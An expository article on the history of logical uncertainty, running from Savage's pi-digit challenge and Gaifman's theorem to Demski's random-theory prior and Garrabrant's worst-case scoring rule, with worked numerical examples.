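# How research on logical uncertainty moved from complete theories to computations

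## What does it mean to be uncertain about a fact that logic already settles?

Logical uncertainty is doubt about statements whose truth or falsity already follows from what a reasoner knows. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, defines it as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. The reference page *Logical Uncertainty* on the discussion site LessWrong describes it as "uncertainty about computations". The subject lies between probability theory, mathematical logic and computer science. Statisticians and philosophers have written about it since at least 1950. In the 2010s it became a central problem of agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal but limited reasoner should think and act.

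The running example is a short program that computes pi and prints a single digit, the 10^100th after the decimal point. A competent programmer could write it in a page, and anyone who knows the language could check it, but nobody can run it to the end. The longest calculation of pi so far reached 314 trillion digits (about 3 × 10^14) and took one server 110 days, according to Live Science's *Pi has been calculated to trillions of digits*. At that pace the 10^100th digit would take roughly 10^85 years, and the pace drops as the numbers grow longer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers did much of the work on this subject, describes the position of someone who has read such a program in *New report*. That reader knows the programming language and the program, but not what the program outputs.

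### Why 10% seems right

Most people put the chance that the program will print a 7 at about one in ten. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) opens with the same digit and points out why this estimate is odd. Computing pi involves no randomness, so whether the digit is a 7 is already determined. No one has proved that the digits of pi are evenly distributed, either.

A number is normal in base ten if each digit has a long-run frequency of 1/10, each pair of digits 1/100, and each block of k digits 10^-k. *Can π generate itself?* (2026) notes that whether pi is normal is still an open question. As statistical evidence that it is, *Digit Statistics of the First 22.4 Trillion Decimal Digits of Pi* (2016) counted every block of up to three digits and found frequencies consistent with normality. According to Eurasia Review's *Pi*, all ten trillion possible blocks of thirteen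 digits appear within the first 294.4 trillion places. These results prove nothing about later digits. Even a proof that pi is normal would not settle what its 10^100th digit is, because changing one digit does not alter any long-run frequency.

The person betting settles on 10% without a proof, because they know no shortcut to the digit and about one in ten claims of the same kind have turned out true. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, say a good reasoner would rely on such frequencies, assuming no efficient method exists for guessing distant digits. They would distrust anyone who felt almost sure, for no reason, that the 10^100th digit was a 9.

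Yuan gives a second example, about prime numbers. Before checking a large number N for divisors, a person can reasonably put the probability that it is prime at 1/ln N, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. Someone who then notices that N is odd should double the probability, to about 1 in 115. N was prime or composite all along, and the person received no outside information, so the probability changed only because they reasoned a little further.

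Suppose someone has tossed a coin and covered it with a hand. Everything the onlookers know is compatible with both heads and tails, so they can't work out the result by thinking and have to look. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate two kinds of uncertainty with a computer whose algorithm is known. An observer may be unsure of its output because an unseen coin toss determined the input. Or the observer may know the whole task, such as reporting whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, but not have worked out the answer. They call the first kind of uncertainty empirical and the second logical.

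The coin and the digit differ in whether the information a person has implies the answer. The text of the program and the rules of arithmetic together imply the digit, but the facts an onlooker knows about the coin do not imply how it landed. The difference is not that the coin is random, because according to LessWrong, a coin that landed heads had zero chance of landing tails, given all the air currents and muscle movements in the toss.

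Most practical doubt mixes the two, and some of it is mundane. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* describes an agent that has to sort a dataset and can choose between quicksort and mergesort. It knows that quicksort is usually faster, but not whether it is faster on this dataset. The agent could find out by running and timing both, but by then it would have already sorted the data and would no longer need to choose.

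### Logical omniscience and Savage's challenge

Standard probability theory does not allow the 10%. It requires that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), since B holds in every situation where A holds. Let φ stand for "the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7". If φ is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic alone, so any statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. φ must then be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, so its probability is 1. If φ is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation, and φ gets probability 0. Garrabrant and colleagues, who give this argument for the 87,653rd digit, trace recognition of the problem to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

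The standard rules of probability assume that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which philosophers call logical omniscience. This doesn't describe people or machines, but it is built into the rules, so simply letting a reasoner assign 10% to a settled fact doesn't remove it. An example on LessWrong involves a bet on whether a distant digit of pi is odd. The bettor gives each parity a probability of 0.5. One of the two is false, and anything follows from a falsehood, including "I will win a billion dollars". By this reasoning, the bettor has at least a 0.5 chance of winning a billion dollars and should pay up to 500 million to take part. The absurd result depends on treating logically equivalent statements as interchangeable. If the digit is in fact even, "the digit is odd" is equivalent to a contradiction, so a theory that gives equivalent statements equal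 probability also gives the contradiction 0.5. A reasoner can assign the two different probabilities only until it notices that they are equivalent, and the standard rules don't cover how a reasoner comes to notice this.

The theory of personal probability treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief and tests them by the bets the person would accept. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), the statistician L. J. Savage challenged the theory with the case of a person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply with the theory, that person would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether one could improve the theory by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking," or whether that would "entail paradox."

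Suppose a ticket pays $10 if the quadrillionth digit of pi is a 7. That digit is about three times as far out as the present record for computing pi, so a server working at the record's pace would need most of a year to reach it. Under the theory, the ticket is worth either $10 or nothing, depending on a digit that no one has seen. A sensible person would offer about a dollar for the ticket without computing the digit.

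Hacking, a philosopher who answered Savage, observed that the problem is entirely general and not specific to pi. Savage had asked for both room for doubt about logical facts and a way to weigh the effort of removing that doubt. Later work made far more progress on the first. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm does not address how to choose what to think about.

Some philosophers answer the challenge by keeping omniscience as a standard for ideally rational beings and saying that the rest of us fall short of it. That may be so, but it doesn't help anyone who has to price the ticket. Another reply is that apparent ignorance of a necessary truth is really ignorance about words. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz grants that this covers some cases, since a person who doubts that a dodecahedron has twelve faces may just not know what "dodecahedron" means. He thinks the hard cases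 are different, because in them people in a sense already know the truth they are ignorant of. Someone can understand decimal notation and division perfectly well without ever having realised that a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. The pi program is also a hard case, because its reader understands every instruction in it.

### Sentences, proofs and theories

Most formal work on the subject assigns probabilities to *sentences*, which are statements in a formal language that are either true or false and have no free variables. "1 + 1 = 2" and the false "1 + 1 = 3" are both sentences. "x > 3" is not, because it has no truth value until x is specified. A *proof* is a finite list of sentences in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. A *theory* is a set of axioms together with everything provable from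 them, and it is *consistent* if it never contains both a sentence and its negation.

Axioms can leave a sentence undecided. Suppose someone will draw a digit from a hat, and a toy language has just two basic sentences, O ("the digit is odd") and L ("the digit is larger than 4"). If the only axiom is "O or L", the theory proves "if not O, then L" but neither proves nor refutes O. A *complete theory* is a consistent theory that contains, for every sentence of its language, either the sentence or its negation. Three complete theories extend the toy theory, and logicians call each one a *completion*. In one, both O and L hold; in another, only O holds; and in the third, only L holds.

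The most important theory here is *Peano Arithmetic* (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. The axioms cover zero, moving to the next number, addition, multiplication, and proof by induction. Two of them are x + 0 = x and x + next(y) = next(x + y). Since 1 is next(0), these give 1 + 1 = 1 + next(0) = next(1 + 0) = next(1), which is 2.

A sentence is *decidable* in PA if PA proves or refutes it, and *undecidable* if PA does neither. (Computer scientists also call a whole class of questions "decidable" if one algorithm can answer them all, but here the word applies to a single sentence in a single theory.) A decidable sentence can be hard to judge at a glance. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a long row of ones joined by plus signs, followed by "is even". A reader has to count the ones to know whether it is true. The standard undecidable example is "PA is consistent",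 which can be written as a sentence about numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, and if everything PA proves is true, PA cannot refute the sentence either.

### "This program outputs 7" as a sentence of arithmetic

PA's language can only express claims about numbers, so a claim about a program has to become a claim about numbers. For example, one small program starts with 1, keeps doubling until the value exceeds 5, and prints the result. The complete record of its run is the list 1, 2, 4, 8.

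A single number can stand for that list. With the entries as exponents of successive primes, the number is 2^1 × 3^2 × 5^4 × 7^8 = 64,854,011,250, and anyone can recover the list by factoring it. "This program outputs 8" then becomes the claim that there exists a number coding a list that starts with 1, doubles at each step, and ends with 8, the only entry above 5. Logicians can express each of these conditions, including the exponents, as a statement about whole numbers whose only operations are addition and multiplication.

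The same method works for any program. Each entry now describes the machine's whole state (the contents of its memory and its place in the program), and the machine's rule for moving from one state to the next replaces the rule "double the one before". Garrabrant and colleagues build the general result into *Logical Induction*. For every computable function f that always returns a value, there is a formula γ(n, v) such that f(n) = y exactly when PA proves "for every v, γ(n, v) holds if and only if v = y". They stress that such a sentence can be written down without computing f. For the pi program, the sentence "this program outputs 7" would fit on a few sheets of paper.

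If the sentence is true, PA can prove it from the record of the run. PA can check that the first state is correct, that each state follows from the one before, and that the last state has 7 as its output, because each check is a calculation with particular numbers and PA can carry out all such calculations. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) states that a true claim about a computation's output is a theorem, because an execution trace proves it. PA can also refute false claims about the output. It proves that the program has only one output, so a proof that the program prints 7 also refutes "it prints 3".

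PA therefore proves one of the ten sentences "this program outputs 0" to "this program outputs 9" and refutes the other nine. For the digit of pi, the proof that traces the program's run step by step would have more than 10^100 lines. A shorter proof may exist, but nobody knows of one.

In a note to its post on the two subproblems, MIRI says the field is called "logical" uncertainty mainly for historical reasons. The researchers were interested in reasoning about software, and because sentences of logic can express claims about software, they treated a question about a program as a question about the probability of a sentence.

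### What the axioms leave open, and what we have not worked out

Once beliefs about mathematics take the form of probabilities for sentences, they can express doubts of two quite different sorts.

One sort of logical uncertainty concerns sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, such as "PA is consistent" for someone who reasons from PA alone. More computing does not help, because there is no proof or refutation to find. Yuan describes this as uncertainty about which of the many structures that satisfy PA's axioms is the true natural numbers. The early formal theories are well suited to the question of what to believe about such sentences, because they spread probability over complete theories, each of which settles the open sentences differently.

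The other sort concerns sentences that the axioms settle but no one has worked out, such as "the pi program outputs 7". A reasoner with unlimited time would end at probability 0 or 1, so the interesting question is what to believe in the meantime. Eurasia Review reports that the thirteen-digit block 8683109988379 was the last of its length to turn up in pi, at around the 294.4 trillionth place. PA proves that this block occurs among the digits, but until the computation was done, people could have at most a well-judged probability that it does.

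A person who is unsure of a mathematical claim cannot always tell whether the axioms settle it and enough computing would reveal the answer, or whether the axioms leave it open. Take the claim that the digits of pi contain an unbroken run of 10^100 sevens. If they do, a program that searches for the run will eventually stop, and the record of its search is a proof in PA. If they do not, the search never ends, and PA may or may not be able to prove that it never ends.

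## How do probabilities for sentences become a distribution over complete theories?

A probability for every sentence of arithmetic makes an infinite table of numbers, and most such tables are nonsense. One of them gives 0.9 to "PA is consistent" and 0.9 to its negation. Two rules are enough to exclude the nonsense. Fix a base theory T, such as PA, and let P give each sentence in T's language a number from 0 to 1. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues call P *coherent* with respect to T if it obeys both:

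1. If T proves A, then P(A) = 1.
2. If T proves that A and B are not both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Other familiar laws follow. T proves that A and "not A" are not both true, so rule 2 gives P(A or not A) = P(A) + P(not A). "A or not A" is a theorem, so rule 1 gives it probability 1. Therefore P(not A) = 1 − P(A), and any sentence that T refutes has probability 0.

Suppose T proves "A implies B". Then A and "not B" cannot both be true, so P(A or not B) = P(A) + 1 − P(B). No probability exceeds 1, so P(A) ≤ P(B). If T also proves "B implies A", the same argument gives P(B) ≤ P(A), so provably equivalent sentences have equal probability. Yuan makes this equality an axiom and derives the rule for negations from it and two other axioms, but the same distributions qualify.

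### An example with three completions

In a language with two basic sentences, A and B, a theory whose only axiom is "A implies B" excludes the case in which A is true and B is false. That leaves three completions, and a reasoner can spread a total weight of 1 over them.

| Completion | A | B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | true | true | 0.2 |
| not A and B | false | true | 0.5 |
| neither | false | false | 0.3 |

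The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the completions that contain it. So P(A) = 0.2, P(B) = 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and the axiom has probability 1. The conditional probability of A given B is P(A and B)/P(B) = 0.2/0.7 = 2/7.

We can also start from the probabilities and recover the weights. Suppose we know only that P is coherent, that P(A) = 0.2 and that P(B) = 0.7. Since A implies B, the sentence "A and B" is equivalent to A and has probability 0.2. The rest of B's probability, 0.5, belongs to "not A and B", and the remaining 0.3 to "neither". If instead P(A) were 0.8 and P(B) were 0.3, "not A and B" would need a weight of −0.5, so no distribution over the completions matches those probabilities.

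### Gaifman's theorem

The same correspondence holds for theories as rich as PA. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the result to the logician Haim Gaifman, who showed in *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964) that every coherent distribution corresponds to a probability measure on the completions of the base theory. P(A) is the measure of the set of completions that contain A.

The theorem needs a measure, which assigns probabilities to sets of completions, because a list of weights for individual completions is no longer enough. PA has uncountably many completions, and at most countably many of them can have positive weight. Similarly, each infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has probability 0, yet the set of sequences that begin with heads has probability 1/2.

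The easy direction is from a measure on completions to a coherent distribution over sentences. Every completion contains all of T's theorems, so theorems get probability 1. If T proves that A and B are not both true, no completion contains both. A completion that contains "A or B" must contain at least one of them, since otherwise it would contain both negations and be inconsistent. The completions that contain "A or B" therefore split into those that contain A and those that contain B, with no overlap, so the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the probabilities of A and B.

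Proving the other direction requires building the measure from P. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) does this for models, which are mathematical structures that make the axioms true. The sentences true in a model form a completion, and every completion has a model, so the same argument works for completions. The set of completions that contain A gets the measure P(A). If two sentences pick out the same set, they are provably equivalent, so P gives them the same number. Rule 2 ensures that the measures of finitely many non-overlapping sets add up.

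A measure must also meet a condition on infinite sequences of sets, which neither rule mentions. If no completion contains every sentence in a sequence of ever stronger sentences, their probabilities must approach 0. They do, because such a sequence contradicts T. A proof of the contradiction has finitely many lines, so it uses only finitely many of the sentences, a property logicians call compactness. The strongest of those sentences implies the others, so it contradicts T by itself and has probability 0, as does every later sentence. Carathéodory's extension theorem then extends the measure in exactly one way to all the sets that can be built from those that single sentences define.

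Hutter and colleagues also describe the distribution as a tree. The root has probability 1, and the forks go through all the sentences of the language in some order. At each fork, one branch takes the next sentence to be true, the other takes it to be false, and the two share the fork's probability. A contradictory branch gets 0. An infinite path along consistent branches decides every sentence, so it is a complete theory. Any division of the probability that follows these rules gives a coherent distribution, and every coherent distribution arises this way. Hutter and colleagues stress that the tree is not an algorithm, because no program can always tell whether a branch is contradictory.

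### Before and after Gaifman

Garrabrant and colleagues trace the study of probabilities on logical sentences to *On the axiomatic treatment of probability* (Łoś, 1955), by the Polish logician Jerzy Łoś. His later paper *Semantic representation of the probability of formulas in formalized theories* (Łoś, 1963) describes a long-standing trend of treating the events of probability theory as formulas, and names Keynes, Jeffreys, Reichenbach and Carnap among its representatives.

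Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, give a different order of events. They credit Rudolf Carnap with the first programme for defining probabilities on formal sentences. Carnap's language had names for objects and a few one-place predicates but no quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"), so it could not express a general law about infinitely many objects. By their account, Gaifman introduced the use of a full first-order language with arbitrary probabilities, and Łoś later suggested a variant. The two histories may refer to different papers by Łoś.

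Dana Scott and Peter Krauss extended Gaifman's work in 1966 to infinitary logic, in which a single sentence can join infinitely many others with "and" or "or". Mathematicians still work on both versions. *Countable infinitary theories admitting an invariant measure* (2017) looks for probability measures on the models of an infinitary theory that don't change when the objects are relabeled. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) starts from rules of inference for conditional probabilities and proves that every system of probabilities obeying them has a probability model.

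### Complete theories as possible worlds

In ordinary probability theory, an event is the set of possible worlds in which it happens. Gaifman and Snir call the models of their language "worlds". The theorem lets complete theories serve as the possible worlds for mathematics, each giving a full account of how everything the axioms leave open might turn out.

This appealed to people who wanted to describe an ideal reasoner. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, written for readers in agent foundations, explains that a bare assignment of numbers to sentences is too weak, since it could give probability 1 to a contradiction. With a measure over models behind the numbers, that is impossible. A coherent distribution can also be read as the end point of inquiry. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as what a reasoner could believe after thinking forever, with everything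 provable proved and consistent probabilities for the rest. (It therefore leaves no doubt about what a program outputs, because PA settles that.)

A reasoner learns about sentences by conditioning, as with coins and dice. In the example, a reasoner who learns B discards the completion in which B is false and rescales the other two weights from 0.2 and 0.5 to 2/7 and 5/7, so A's probability rises from 0.2 to about 0.29. If the reasoner learns "not A" instead, the probability of B falls from 0.7 to 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Accepting a new axiom is also conditioning. In Yuan's example, a reasoner who believes PA comes to believe that PA is consistent, and conditioning on the new belief removes every model in which PA is inconsistent.

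Gaifman and Snir proved that such a reasoner can expect to reach the truth. Suppose it learns the truth values of a list of sentences one by one, and any two worlds differ on at least one sentence in the list. Then, with probability 1, its probability for any hypothesis tends to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. Two reasoners with different priors also come to agree if neither gives probability 0 to something the other thinks possible. Gaifman and Snir call these results "inner answers" because "with probability 1" means by the reasoner's own prior. They also point out that the theorem gives no estimate of how long the process takes.

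A sentence that starts with probability 0 keeps it whatever the evidence. Gaifman and Snir call it dogmatic to give probability 0 to a consistent sentence. They also found that a less dogmatic prior must be more complex, meaning that defining its values takes a more complicated formula of arithmetic.

### Learning a general law from its instances

Hutter and colleagues asked what probability a reasoner should give to a new sentence when the reasoner already has probabilities for some others. They worked in higher-order logic, which allows statements about functions and properties as well as individual objects, and began by listing what they wanted from a solution. The probabilities should agree with what the reasoner already knows and support a consistent method of inference, which should reduce to ordinary deduction when every probability is 0 or 1. The reasoner should also be able to learn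 by Bayes' rule, approach the truth in the long run, and become confident of a general law by seeing instances of it.

The method changes a prior as little as possible to make it agree with existing beliefs, measuring the change by relative entropy. Suppose the reasoner in the example comes to think that B is 90% likely. The two completions that contain B now share 0.9 in the old ratio of 2 to 5, and "neither" gets 0.1. A's probability becomes 0.9 × 2/7, or about 0.26. If the beliefs are certainties, the method reduces to ordinary conditioning, and all their logical consequences get probability 1.

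General laws are harder to assign reasonable probabilities to. If the ravens are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a prior treats the colour of each as a separate toss of a fair coin, the first n ravens are all black with probability 1/2^n. The law "all ravens are black" cannot be more probable than this for any n, so its probability is 0. A reasoner with this prior is certain that a non-black raven exists, and stays certain however many black ravens it sees. After a million black ravens, it still gives the next one an even chance of being black.

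A better prior puts 0.1 on the law and spreads the remaining 0.9 over the coin tosses. The probability that the first n ravens are black is then 0.1 + 0.9/2^n. Given that they are, the law has probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/2^n), which is 78% after five ravens and over 99% after ten.

Giving the law a positive probability is not sufficient. If the law has probability 0.1 but the probability that the first n ravens are black levels off at 0.3, confidence in the law never rises above 1/3. To exclude this, the probability of a universal sentence has to equal the limit of the probabilities of its finite parts:

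P(for all x, F(x)) = lim P(F(1) and F(2) and … and F(n)) as n grows.

Scott and Krauss named this *Gaifman's condition*. It doesn't follow from coherence. In the case that levels off, the missing 0.2 goes to completions that contain "raven 1 is black", "raven 2 is black" and so on for every number, together with "some raven is not black". Such a theory is consistent, since a proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of the instances. Its models have extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones, and the raven that is not black has one of these extra numbers. A distribution satisfies Gaifman's condition exactly when it gives measure 0 to models in which something fits a description but nothing with a name does.

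Hutter and colleagues proved that a reasoner can confirm every universal law that holds in some model without such unnamed exceptions if and only if its prior meets two requirements. The prior must satisfy Gaifman's condition and give positive probability to every sentence that has a model of this kind. They call the second requirement the Cournot condition, after the nineteenth-century mathematician who held that an event of probability zero does not happen.

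They also proved that a prior of this kind exists for any language with countably many symbols. To construct one, they list all the sentences that have a suitable model and choose one such model for each. The i-th model gets a weight of 1/(i(i+1)), so the first three weights are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. The weights add up to 1, and every sentence on the list is true in at least one model with a positive weight.

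The existence theorem does not extend to a prior that gives every consistent sentence positive probability. For example, "PA is consistent" means that no number codes a proof of a contradiction from PA. If PA is consistent, it proves this for each individual number, so every finite conjunction of these instances has probability 1. Gaifman's condition then gives the whole sentence probability 1, and its negation gets probability 0 even though it is consistent with PA.

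The same reasoning, repeated for sentences with more quantifiers, gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic. The set of all these truths is then the only completion of PA with any weight. Gaifman and Snir accept this because all worlds in their framework agree about arithmetic and differ only on empirical matters, such as the colour of ravens or the fall of a coin. But the condition that allows learning from instances is a problem for anyone who wants to express doubt about mathematics, because it removes that doubt in advance. Sawin and Demski later proved a theorem about this conflict for priors that a program can approximate.

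No program can carry out the construction with the weights 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, because no algorithm can determine which sentences have a suitable model. Hutter and colleagues therefore describe the reasoning agent they sketch as fictitious, and say the main remaining challenge is to find workable approximations.

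## How did researchers try to construct a prior over complete theories?

In 2012, the same year Hutter and colleagues published their construction, Abram Demski of the University of Southern California described a prior that a program can at least approximate, in *Logical Prior Probability*. A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner starts with before seeing evidence. Demski proposed building complete theories at random, one sentence at a time. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the finished theory.

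Demski started from Ray Solomonoff's prior for predicting sequences of 0s and 1s. A sequence's probability under this prior is the chance that a universal computer prints it when given random bits as its program. A short program is more likely to come up by chance than a long one, so simple sequences get most of the probability. If we number all mathematical sentences and let the nth bit stand for the truth value of the nth sentence, the prior gives positive probability to sequences in which both A and "not A" are true, because nothing in it connects their bits. Demski therefore built the logic into the drawing process.

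### Drawing a theory one sentence at a time

The process has three steps:

1. Draw a random sentence.
2. Keep it if it is consistent with the sentences kept so far, and otherwise discard it.
3. Go back to step 1, and continue forever.

A simple random grammar generates the sentences by choosing each part (a connective, a quantifier, a variable and so on) with a fixed probability. Symbols are numbered, and in Demski's example the grammar generates each number one digit at a time, with a probability of 1/11 for each of the ten digits and 1/11 for stopping. The number 7 therefore has probability 1/11², or 1 in 121, and 4071 has probability 1/11⁵, or 1 in 161,051.

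A longer sentence takes more choices, so it is less likely on any one draw. Short sentences tend to come up early, when they have few earlier sentences to contradict. A theory with a few short axioms is therefore more likely to emerge than one with long or numerous axioms.

The result is coherent because the process produces a complete theory. The grammar gives every sentence A a positive chance at each draw, so with probability 1 A will eventually come up. If A is consistent with the sentences kept so far, the process keeps it. If not, those sentences imply "not A", and the process keeps "not A" the next time it comes up. Either way, the finished theory contains exactly one of the two.

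The resulting probabilities satisfy both rules for coherence. A theorem never contradicts a consistent set of sentences, so the process keeps every theorem with probability 1. If A and B cannot both be true, no finished theory contains both. A finished theory contains "A or B" exactly when it contains one of them, so the chance of "A or B" is the sum of the chances of A and B. In terms of Gaifman's theorem, the process draws at random from a measure on completions of pure logic if it starts with nothing, or on completions of PA if it starts with PA's axioms.

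### A run with three sentences

Suppose the generator draws A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/4, and "not both A and B" with probability 1/4. Any two of these sentences are consistent, but all three together are not. The process therefore keeps the first two to appear and rejects the third.

Repeated sentences change nothing, so only the order in which sentences first appear matters. After A, B and "not both" are equally likely to come next. After B or "not both", A is twice as likely to come next as the remaining sentence.

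| First sentence | Second sentence | Chance | Resulting theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | A and B |
| B | A | 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6 | A and B |
| A | not both | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | A and not B |
| not both | A | 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6 | A and not B |
| B | not both | 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12 | B and not A |
| not both | B | 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12 | B and not A |

"A and B" has probability 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12. "A and not B" also has probability 5/12, so P(A) = 10/12 = 5/6. "B and not A" has probability 1/6, so P(B) = 5/12 + 2/12 = 7/12. A is the most likely sentence because it tends to come up first, before anything can exclude it. The theory in which A and B are both false has probability 0 only because this small generator never produces "not A" or "not B". Demski's grammar can produce every sentence, so every consistent sentence has a positive chance of coming first and being accepted.

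### Estimating the probabilities

No program can carry out step 2 exactly, because no algorithm can determine for every list of sentences whether it is consistent. A program can search for a contradiction, however, and an exhaustive search will eventually find one if it exists. To estimate P(A), Demski's algorithm draws many theories, one per round, and spends more time on the search in each round. Round t goes as follows:

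1. Start with an empty list.
2. Draw a sentence, add it to the list, and search the list for a contradiction for time t. If the search finds one, remove the sentence.
3. Repeat step 2 until the list contains A or "not A", and record which.

The estimate is the share of rounds that ended with A. Early rounds can be wrong because their searches are too short. In the example with three sentences, suppose each round lasts until all three have appeared, and a search needs 1,000 units of time to find the contradiction between them. The first 999 rounds wrongly keep all three, and every later round is correct. After a million rounds, the 999 incorrect ones raise the estimate for B by only about 0.0004.

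Demski's proof for the full language uses the same idea. As t grows, the chance that a round contains an undetected contradiction falls towards 0, so sound rounds eventually far outnumber the others and the estimate converges to P(A). The algorithm is an *approximation scheme*, a program that outputs a sequence of improving probabilities for each sentence as it runs. These probabilities are coherent in the limit, but the output doesn't show how close they are to it.

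Demski saw some merit in the algorithm's intermediate estimates. If a proof of a sentence is too long to find in the time allowed, the algorithm treats the sentence like an unprovable one and judges it by how well it fits the evidence. A general law would then tend to gain probability as its instances turned out true, even before anyone found the proof. He said he could not make this precise without further assumptions about the approximation, and he did not present the prior as a full solution to logical omniscience.

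He also asked how well the prior would predict sequences, which was Solomonoff's original task. He conjectured that it would match a mixture of all programs that print bits in any order, with programs removed if they contradict themselves. He meant that neither would need more than a constant multiple of the evidence the other needs to reach the same conclusion.

### Garrabrant's worst-case score

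In 2013 Garrabrant was working on a different prior, which comes from a rule for scoring probabilities. Each sentence φ has a positive weight μ(φ), such as 2^−length, so that short sentences count for more. If M is a model of the base theory, the score of a probability assignment P in M is

Bayes(M, P) = Σ μ(φ) log₂ P(φ) + Σ μ(φ) log₂ (1 − P(φ)),

where the first sum runs over the sentences true in M and the second over the sentences false in M. The score is at most 0, and it is closer to 0 the more probability P gives to the truths of M and the less it gives to the falsehoods. Since the base theory doesn't determine which model is the right one, Garrabrant looked at the lowest score P gets in any model. His prior is the assignment for which this worst-case score is as high as possible.

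Suppose exactly one of three sentences is true, and each has weight 1. Whichever sentence is true, assigning probability 1/2 to each scores −3, and assigning 1/3 to each scores log₂(1/3) + 2 log₂(2/3), or about −2.75. The coherent assignment 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 scores −1.83 if the first sentence is true, but −3.42 if it is not. Assigning 1/3 to each sentence gives the best worst-case score.

Garrabrant proved that there is always exactly one best assignment, and that it is coherent. It is unique because if two assignments tied for the best worst case, taking the geometric mean of their odds for each sentence would give a new assignment that beat both. He also found that an assignment is coherent exactly when no change would improve its score in every model by at least some fixed amount. In the example, moving from 1/2 to 1/3 gains about 0.25 in all three models. The largest such gain measures how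 far an assignment is from coherence, which is useful because computable assignments generally have to be incoherent.

In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant describes his updating scheme for computing the prior that the score defines. The scheme finds sets of sentences whose probabilities should add up to 1 but don't, and shifts the probabilities to correct the total. He conjectured, but did not prove, that repeated corrections would lead to the assignment with the best worst-case score.

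In December 2013 Garrabrant told Demski about the proposal, and Demski replied that it was either wrong or equivalent to his own. The two began working together and tried to prove the conjecture. They gave up on the proposal in 2014, after noticing that a single observation could sometimes drastically lower the probability of another sentence. Garrabrant later wrote that Demski had been right and that his prior was better.

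### Faults that a different prior could repair

Soares (2016) points out in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* that Demski's prior cannot be conditioned on PA, which would be the natural way to apply it to numbers. PA has probability 0 under the prior, so conditioning on it would mean dividing by 0. PA has infinitely many induction axioms, one for each property that its language can express. The axiom for a property states that if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

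The process draws these axioms separately. After any finite number of draws, some are still undecided, and the process is about as likely to draw the negation of an undecided axiom first as the axiom itself. The chance that the theory includes all of them is a product of infinitely many such chances. Even if each axiom had a 99% chance given the ones before it, a thousand would all be included only about once in 23,000 runs, and the chance of including infinitely many would be zero.

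This argument holds if the language contains only the symbols of arithmetic. Demski's language also has unlimited spare predicate symbols, which let a single sentence imply all of PA. The sentence can use one spare symbol to mean "x has property number n", describe how the symbol works, and state induction once for all n. Since this sentence is consistent, PA has a very small but positive probability in the original prior.

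There are two ways to avoid relying on such a sentence. One is to draw programs instead of sentences, so that a single draw can add infinitely many axioms. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes this version, which is by Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant. The other is to put PA's axioms in the set before the first draw, which gives them all probability 1.

But starting with an axiom can give a different probability from conditioning on it. In the example with three sentences, the probability of A conditional on "not both" is (5/12)/(7/12) = 5/7, or about 0.71. If "not both" is in the set from the start, only the order of A and B matters, and A comes first with probability 2/3, or about 0.67. *The Two-Update Problem, Part 2* explains that the same mismatch arises when someone uses a newly found proof to improve an approximation to the prior, because the improvement is generally not a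 Bayesian update either. According to *The Two-Update Problem, Part 1*, Demski and Garrabrant worked on this problem for some time and moved on to other questions without solving it.

Another fault concerns statistics. In December 2013, MIRI held a workshop on priors for mathematics. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn, 2013) lists four properties the participants wanted. The participants imagined a mathematician who keeps only a limited set of sentences in mind.

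- A program should be able to compute the prior and quickly approximate the effect of a new axiom.
- The probabilities should approach a coherent limit as the set of sentences grows, whatever the order in which they are added.
- A sentence of length ℓ should have a probability of at least 2^−ℓ, unless coherence forces it to be 0.
- If the mathematician learns that 90% of a long list of sentences are true, each sentence on the list should get a probability of about 0.9, unless there is a logical reason to treat it differently.

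Hahn judged that Demski's prior, adapted to a limited set of sentences, has the second and third properties. A program could compute it, but probably not quickly. Paul Christiano, a researcher at the workshop, noticed that it also seems to lack the fourth.

An example with ten sentences shows the problem. The sentences have no logical connection with one another, and the only other information is that exactly nine are true, so each should be false with probability 1/10. If the process reaches them in order of length, it is as likely to draw the first sentence as its negation, so the first is false with probability 1/2. If it is false, the other nine must be true. If it is true, the second is equally likely to be true or false, so the second is false with probability 1/4 overall. The third is false with probability 1/8, and so on, down to 1/512 for both the ninth and the tenth.

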